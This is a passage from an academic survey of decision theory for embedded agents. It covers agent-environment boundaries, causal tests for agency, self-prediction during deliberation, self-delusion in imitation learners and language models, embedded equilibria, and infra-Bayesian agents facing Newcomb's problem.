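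One of Garrabrant's aims was to make models of agents less sensitive to exactly where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. A traditional model has to specify whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says. A frame can instead cover every fact she can make true or false, including both the movement and the words. He hoped that inputs and outputs defined this way would also have useful approximate versions.

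The definitions are still all or nothing. In another umbrella example, a meteor may strike the earth before the agent is born. This possibility alone means that the agent controls nothing, because none of its options guarantees that it carries an umbrella in every state of the environment. Similarly, if the agent mistakes rain for sun in any state, it can't carry out the policy of using an umbrella in exactly the rainy worlds, so it no longer observes the rain. The theory has an operation called assuming, which deletes states such as the meteor. This restores the agent's control, but the modeller must decide which possibilities to ignore. An approximate boundary would presumably need a way to represent the meteor as improbable.

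### Models that assume a boundary

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* assumes a fixed boundary between agent and environment and examines what an agent could do with it. A Cartesian world model contains environmental states, observations, internal states and actions, joined by maps. What the agent observes depends on the environment, its internal state depends on what it observes, and the next environmental state depends on its action. A decision map gives an action for each internal state. In a thermostat, this map connects a few internal states to even fewer actions.

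An agent with such a model can compare single actions or decision maps, and comparing decision maps is closer to choosing a policy. To evaluate a different decision map, the agent replaces its current map and keeps all the other components. This is surgery on the agent's side of the boundary, with the same limitation as the earlier kind. If a predictor's forecast belongs to the initial state of the environment, it stays the same when the decision map changes, so the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The post acknowledges that its construction leaves out these "acausal implications" and lists finding a way to include them as an open problem.

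The environment can depend on how the agent decides even when it contains no predictor. People choose what to type into a search engine based on what they think it can answer, so a question-answering system that can handle only obvious questions will probably receive mostly obvious questions. The model treats these inputs as coming from the environment, but their distribution depends on the system's decision map. The post classes this dependence as acausal, although users' ordinary experience with the system would be enough to produce it. A modeller who included that experience could represent the dependence with normal causal arrows.

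The post concedes that such boundaries are "part of the map, not the territory". It isn't clear how an agent would be affected by discovering this about itself. The discovery may do little harm, since people who once thought of themselves as separate from the physical world kept making decisions after learning that they were made of atoms. But an agent might also begin to count "become a different type of agent" among its actions, or start to think of itself as the whole universe. Either change would give it a different set of options, even though nothing outside it had changed.

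### Locating agents by experiment

If where the boundary lies were an empirical matter, an experiment might reveal it. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, proposes one that uses mechanised causal graphs. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

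Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. The test has three steps.

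1. Change one mechanism in a way the mouse can learn about, for example by putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time.
2. Check whether the mouse's policy changes. Going left now succeeds with probability 0.7, so a mouse that wants cheese will switch.
3. Remove the effects of the mouse's choice and repeat the experiment. If its policy no longer responds, it was adapting for the sake of those effects.

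The experimenter can also find out what the mouse is after. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022) explains that the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position did not affect whether it got the cheese, so it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.

Whether some systems count as agents depends on how much of their history the experimenter includes. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, a program that has stopped learning is an agent only when considered together with the training process that produced it.

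The labels also depend on which variables the modeller chooses. Kenton and colleagues consider the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and accuracy is the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the test identifies the thermometer as the decision. If she leaves out accuracy, the thermometer becomes the goal. None of these descriptions is unreasonable, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to a frame.

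The paper reports two failures of the test that bear on copies and predictors. When a human and a robot have the same goal, the test assigns all their decisions to a single agent, so it would not distinguish one agent on several machines from several agents that want the same thing. In the second failure, one agent's act affects a second agent's payoff but not its own, and the second agent's act affects the first's payoff. Because the second agent adapts to the first's policy, that policy influences the first agent's own payoff. The test doesn't detect this influence and classifies the first agent's act as a chance event. The million in Newcomb's problem also depends on the player through someone else's response to a policy.

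So the experiment can provide evidence about causal influence between variables that an outsider has already chosen and knows how to change. This is an advantage over drawing the graph by intuition. But the experiment detects the effects of a system's acts, and causal and functional decision theorists disagree about whether anything besides those effects should vary with the decision.

### Divisions made for a purpose

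This suggests that there are many ways to divide the world, and that which one is useful depends on what the modeller wants to know. An engineer repairing one of two servers should treat the other as part of its environment, while a customer placing an order should treat both as one agent. A person choosing a snack can ignore the difference between apples and oranges unless she is allergic to one of them.

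Once the purpose is fixed, the choice of variables isn't arbitrary. Someone who wants to predict the payoffs of different policies in Newcomb's problem will predict badly if she holds the forecast constant while changing the policy, because with a good predictor nearly everyone who tries to collect 1,001,000 gets 1,000. Someone who wants to know what would happen if a thief removed the money from a full box needs the contents as a separate variable. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use only variables that they know how to measure and change. By that standard, the contents are a better variable than the prediction's correctness, since anyone can put money into a box, but changing whether the prediction is correct requires changing the prediction, the contents or the act. A causal theorist will welcome this advice, but it isn't neutral support for her view, because it already assumes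 that the relevant divisions are between things an intervention can change separately.

Differences in purpose also explain some disagreements about Newcomb's problem. Sjölander's policymaker, who decides which theory everyone will follow before the predictor looks at them, has a different purpose from a player standing in front of the boxes, so it makes sense for them to hold different things fixed. But a one-boxer and a two-boxer may both be standing there with the same beliefs about the predictor and the same wish for as much money as possible. The one-boxer holds the predictor's correctness fixed, while the two-boxer holds the contents of the boxes fixed. No difference in purpose explains this disagreement, unless their purposes already include a view about which outcomes are alternatives to each other.

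## Agents that predict their own actions

A causal model that contains an agent includes the probability that she performs each act. Surgery discards these probabilities, while an agent who conditions on her act relies on them. Some philosophers think an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to her own acts while she is still choosing among them.

### Whether deliberation leaves room for prediction

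Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the main defenders of this view. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of it. Under the weak thesis, a deliberating agent doesn't give any of her options a probability of zero or one. Under the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis is close to common sense, since an agent who is certain what she will do has nothing left to decide. The chicken rule enforces a similar principle. The strong thesis is more surprising, but it covers only the present choice, and Levi allows an agent to predict what she will choose next week.

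The argument for the strong thesis starts by linking belief to betting. Suppose someone is equally willing to buy or sell, for 90 dollars, a bet that pays 200 dollars if it rains. Her betting rate is 90/200 = 0.45, and on this view that is also her probability for rain.

Spohn pointed out in 1977 that bets on one's own acts don't work this way. Suppose an agent values going to the cinema at 8 and staying at home at 5. A bet that costs 40 and pays 44 if she stays at home (a betting rate of 0.91) would make staying worth 5 + 4 = 9, so she should buy the bet and stay. A bet that costs 1 and pays 3 (a rate of 0.33) would make staying worth only 7, so she should refuse it and go out. Her choice depends only on the net gain, so no betting rate measures how likely she thinks she is to stay at home.

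Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a different argument, which runs as follows for the same agent.

1. Probabilities are useful in deliberation because they determine expected utilities, and therefore fair betting rates.
2. The agent controls what she does. If someone offers her a bet on going to the cinema, "buy the bet and go" is one of her options.
3. She prefers the cinema anyway, so this option benefits her at any price below the stake. Her betting rate for going is therefore 1, which makes her certain that she will go.
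4. By the weak thesis, an act that she is certain she won't perform isn't open to her. Staying at home is therefore not an option.
5. The same reasoning applies to every choice. The acts that a theory of rational choice permits would always be the only acts available, so the theory would never rule anything out.

Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent has probabilities for her options. He allows that she could have them without contradiction, but she couldn't use them to calculate expected utilities, so they would be useless in her deliberation.

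Rabinowicz objects to the third step. An agent who doubts that she will go to the cinema after paying for the bet may refuse to buy it, even if she would accept the bet and the outing as a package. Levi answers that an agent with such doubts doesn't control the outing, so she is predicting it rather than choosing it. His reply rescues the argument but requires a very strict notion of choice, since people often choose things they aren't sure they will carry out.

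The bets also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. The same agent would pay up to 7 for a bet that pays 10 if she stays at home, because 5 + 10 − 7 = 8. Her rate of 0.7 for staying and Levi's rate of 1 for going add up to 1.7, but the probabilities of two exclusive acts can't add up to more than 1. The simplest explanation is that a bet on her own act gives her an incentive to perform it. This makes betting a poor way to measure self-prediction, but it doesn't show that she has no probabilities for her own acts.

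### What the thesis would change

The strong thesis seems to be a problem for EDT, because the usual definition of the probability of an outcome given an act divides by the probability of the act. Rabinowicz replies that an agent could have the conditional probabilities without the unconditional ones. But he warns that an agent with too many conditional probabilities is committed to unconditional ones as well. Suppose a Newcomb agent thinks that the box is full with probability 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both. She also thinks that she will take one box with probability 0.99 if the box is full and 0.01 if it is empty. These four figures are consistent only if her probability of taking one box is 0.5.

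Levi uses a similar point to dismiss Newcomb's problem. If the problem specifies how often people do what the predictor forecast, the agent needs a probability for each forecast to work out how likely it is given her act. Those probabilities also give her a probability for the act, so Levi concludes that this isn't a proper decision problem. But the problem can instead specify how often the predictor is right about people who take one box and about people who take both, a condition Neal makes explicit. An evidential theorist needs nothing more, so Levi's objection applies only to one way of stating the problem.

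The strong thesis also affects CDT. An agent who obeyed it couldn't make the causal theorist's calculation in Death in Damascus, because that calculation relies on a prediction of her own act. Levi accepts this and thinks the thesis counts against both theories wherever they conflict.

The causal theorist James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 that agents can predict their own acts. According to *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, much of this dispute is about words, especially whether an intention counts as a special kind of belief. Joyce also defends an Evidential Autonomy Thesis, roughly that a deliberating agent may set aside her evidence about what she is likely to do. This thesis gives Levi most of what he wanted, because an agent's predictions about her own acts no longer constrain her choice.

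Alan Hájek rejects the thesis altogether in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He objects that an agent's probabilities for her options would vanish when she began to deliberate and reappear when she finished, without any evidence to explain either change. She would also lack probabilities for other events that depend on her choice. If Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq, he couldn't have a probability for her worrying. Onlookers could still predict his choice, although he usually has better evidence about it than they do.

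Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are common when thinking takes time. Their example is a detective who was 75% confident at lunch that the butler did it and is now considering new evidence. Saying that she is 75% confident would be misleading, but she has no new figure yet. Deliberation is a similar kind of updating, in which the agent settles what she will do by working out what to do. They concede that one could still call the old figure her credence, which makes part of the disagreement verbal. Their reply shows that a gap is harmless, but not that every deliberator must have one.

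Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* defends a middle position, that an agent can have probabilities for her own acts but they have a different role when she is deciding what to do. The paper uses an example from Berislav Marušić. Someone who has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions is thinking of training for a marathon. Someone else will run only if she wins a place in a lottery, and her chance is also 30%. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first runner would be wrong to treat her training like a lottery ticket, because whether she keeps training is up to her. Her record is still useful because it shows that she may need help.

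### Learning from one's own past acts

The strong thesis doesn't prevent an agent from treating an act as evidence once it has acted, because deliberation is then over. An agent that acts repeatedly therefore has to decide what its earlier acts are evidence of. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how a program that imitates an expert can get this wrong.

In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it, and a program learns to predict the expert. If the program has to choose without being told where the prize is, it picks a box at random. But in the examples it learned from, the opened box always contained the prize, so when it conditions on its own choice, it becomes certain that it has picked the right box, whichever one it picked.

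Their example, a slot machine with five arms, shows how the error can grow. The best arm pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the imitating program, which doesn't know which arm is best, pulls arm 3 twice and wins nothing.

1. At the start, the odds that arm 3 is the best are 1 to 4, a probability of 1/5.
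2. The program treats its first pull as if the expert had made it. The pull is six times as likely if arm 3 is the best (0.6 against 0.1), while the missing reward is a third as likely (0.25 against 0.75). Together they double the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 1/3.
3. The second failure doubles the odds again, to 1 to 1. The program now gives arm 3 a probability of 1/2.

Each failure makes the program more confident in arm 3. The repair is to treat its own pulls as interventions. Let θ be the best arm, a the pull and o the result, and let ∝ mean "is proportional to". Then

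Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The intervention removes the factor for the pull, as in the truncated factorisation. The agent therefore updates only on the missing reward, and each failure divides the odds by three.

| Probability that arm 3 is the best | At the start | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
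| Pulls as evidence | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pulls as interventions | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for twenty rounds. Two of the three programs that conditioned on their pulls settled on a wrong arm. One of them pulled that arm nineteen times, although it paid out only five times. All three programs that intervened were mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Three runs only illustrate the result, but the formulas explain it.

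Language models have the same problem because they generate text by predicting what a person would write next. A model that invents an item on a menu may then treat its own sentence as information about the menu. The error is small if other evidence already reveals the hidden facts. To fix the problem, *Shaking the foundations* proposes training in which the model acts first and an expert then reveals what she would have done. The model's score depends on the probability it gave the expert's action. A model trained this way learns to treat its own past actions as interventions.

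Surgery clearly succeeds here, but this doesn't decide between CDT and EDT. The program's pulls carry no information about the best arm because only the expert knows which arm that is. An evidential theorist who knew this would ignore the pulls too. The program's mistake is to apply a correct model of the expert to itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the agent's act does come from a process it shares with its twin.

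### Planning a sequence of acts

Everitt and colleagues study agents that have a model of themselves. A hidden state s influences both what the agent observes and what it does, and the model μ gives every possible act a positive probability. The model therefore satisfies the weak thesis and violates the strong one.

Let h be the history so far, a the next act, e the next observation and u(e) its utility. The agent plans with a policy π up to a fixed final step. The action-evidential value of an act is

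V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

where the sum runs over the possible observations and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with the policy afterwards. This agent conditions on one act at a time. But its later acts may also be evidence about the hidden state, so it could condition on its whole future policy. That gives another version of EDT. The versions differ only in the probability that they use for the next observation, which depends on how much weight they give to each hidden state.

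| Theory | Probability of the next observation | Weight on hidden state s |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | μ(e \| h, a) | μ(s \| h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | μ(e \| h, π) | μ(s \| h, π) |
| Causal | μ(e \| h, do(a)) | μ(s \| h) |

CDT has only one version because intervening on later acts doesn't change the prediction of the next observation. The interventions cut the arrows into those acts, so the acts give no evidence about the hidden state, and a later act can't cause an earlier observation. Everitt and colleagues prove that μ(e | h, do(π)) = μ(e | h, do(a)).

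A version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing shows the difference. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time and a box that is equally likely to be full or empty beforehand, the plans have these values:

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
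| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The action-evidential agent expects to find the box full half the time, because looking is not evidence about its contents. The policy-evidential agent also treats its plan to take one box afterwards as evidence, so it expects to find the box full. But it wouldn't carry out that plan, because once it can see the contents, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more. Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would still follow later, so both evidential agents take one box without looking. The causal agent takes both boxes and is indifferent to looking first.

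The action-evidential and policy-evidential agents choose differently in a problem about a parasite that makes people fond of cats and infects half the population. The illness it causes lowers utility by 10. A doctor can remove the parasite before it does any harm, but treatment lowers utility by 4. Anyone who skips the doctor may meet a kitten, which infected people are more likely to stroke. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it gets treated. The policy-evidential agent treats the fact that it wouldn't stroke a kitten as evidence that it is healthy. It values skipping the doctor at −3.5, so it doesn't go.

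This result depends on an arbitrary detail of the model. People who fall ill without meeting a kitten also take a meaningless second act, which matches the agent's policy only half the time, so conditioning on the policy discards half of those patients. Without that act, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would pay too. Details like this can affect any agent that conditions on its whole policy, because it treats everything it might do as evidence.

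The causal agent is sensitive to a different modelling choice. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can remove the hidden state and treat all the uncertainty as chance, without changing the probability of any sequence of acts and observations. This doesn't change how the evidential agents behave, but the causal agent now agrees with the action-evidential one because it has no hidden state left to hold fixed. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

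All three of Everitt's agents treat their past acts as evidence. Even the causal agent does so, because it intervenes only on its next act and its weight μ(s | h) depends on everything it has done so far. Ortega's imitator must not treat its own past acts as evidence, because its model describes the expert's behaviour, whereas the models of Everitt's agents describe the agents' own.

### Predicting oneself as part of the universe

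Everitt and colleagues admit that their graphs leave out the logical connection between an agent and a copy of it. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) let the agent discover such connections by prediction. Their agent considers hypotheses about whole universes, each including both its own behaviour and its surroundings. It predicts its acts along with its observations and updates on both. If the universes it finds most likely contain another agent that behaves as it does, its act becomes evidence about what the other agent will do. It then chooses as EDT recommends.

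This can lead an agent to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent considers two universes. In the first, the other player is a copy and always makes the same move. In the second, the players choose independently and each cooperates half the time. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is better in a single round if the probability that the moves match is above 3/4, which requires the agent to assign the first universe a probability above 1/2. If the agent starts by assigning it 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. Each round in which the moves match doubles these odds, so after four matches they are 16 to 9, and the agent cooperates without having to read the other player's code.

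The general results concern a new kind of equilibrium, called an embedded equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, each player's policy is best when she holds the others' policies fixed. In an embedded equilibrium, she also takes into account how her behaviour is correlated with theirs, so identical twins can cooperate. Spohn had proposed a related idea and supported it with his reflexive decision theory. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each policy only has to be best according to the player's own beliefs about these correlations. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to policies that are approximately in subjective embedded equilibrium.

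The proof assumes that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth. This is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains other agents that are predicting this one. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it with an idealised agent that extends AIXI. This agent considers every computable universe, gives simpler ones more weight, and relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that consult the same device. They also prove that such an agent always expects some similarity between itself and its environment, because describing two similar agents takes a shorter program than describing two unrelated ones.

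None of this guarantees that agents will cooperate. Suppose two copies have always defected. Their observations fit the hypothesis that the other is a copy and the hypothesis that the other defects whatever happens equally well. An agent that believes the second hypothesis will keep defecting, and nothing it observes will correct it. Its policy is best according to its beliefs, which is all that a subjective equilibrium requires. This is a milder form of the problem with spurious counterfactuals, since the agent never tests its beliefs about an act it never performs.

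The framework also rejects Spohn and Levi's strong thesis completely, since the agent always has probabilities for its own acts. Whether those acts are good evidence depends on the grain of truth condition, which requires at least one of the agent's hypotheses to correctly describe how its acts arise. Treating one's own acts as evidence lets twins cooperate, but it leads Ortega's imitator to deceive itself because the imitator has no such hypothesis.

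### Predictors that respond to a policy

An agent with limited computing power can't consider every computable universe, so the true one is probably not among its hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for such agents. The agent may have a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues tested an implementation on Newcomb's problem and other tasks in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026).

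In their version, the transparent box holds 1 dollar and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor forecasts one box. The agent's policy is a probability p of taking one box. The predictor reads this policy and, with accuracy α, forecasts one box with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The agent's average reward is 10q + (1 − p). Raising p from 0 to 1 changes this by 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of α = 0.9, always taking one box earns 9 and always taking both earns 2. Over 1,000 episodes at each of several accuracies, the agent consistently chose the best policy, switching from taking both boxes to taking one at 0.55.

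The experiment provides little support for infra-Bayesianism in particular. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty to apply the worst-case rule to. Any agent that maximised the same formula would have done as well, including one that chose its policy by surgery. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the policy as well as the act.

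The worst-case rule matters in another of their experiments, where the better of two slot-machine arms may occasionally lose 1,000. When 99% of the worlds contained this trap but an ordinary Bayesian agent expected it in only 1%, that agent took the loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of the worlds contained the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median shortfall of 39.6 from the best policy, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

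Newcomb's problem would be harder for an agent that had to learn the value of each act from experience. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent takes one box half the time. The predictor reads only the policy, so the opaque box is full in half the rounds, whichever act the agent performs. Taking one box then earns 5 on average and taking both earns 6. An agent that learns from these averages will take both boxes more often, and the opaque box will be full less often, but taking both will always seem better by 1. The agent ends up taking both every time and earning 1 instead of 10. It could discover its mistake only by comparing its average earnings under different policies, because taking both earns more under any single policy.
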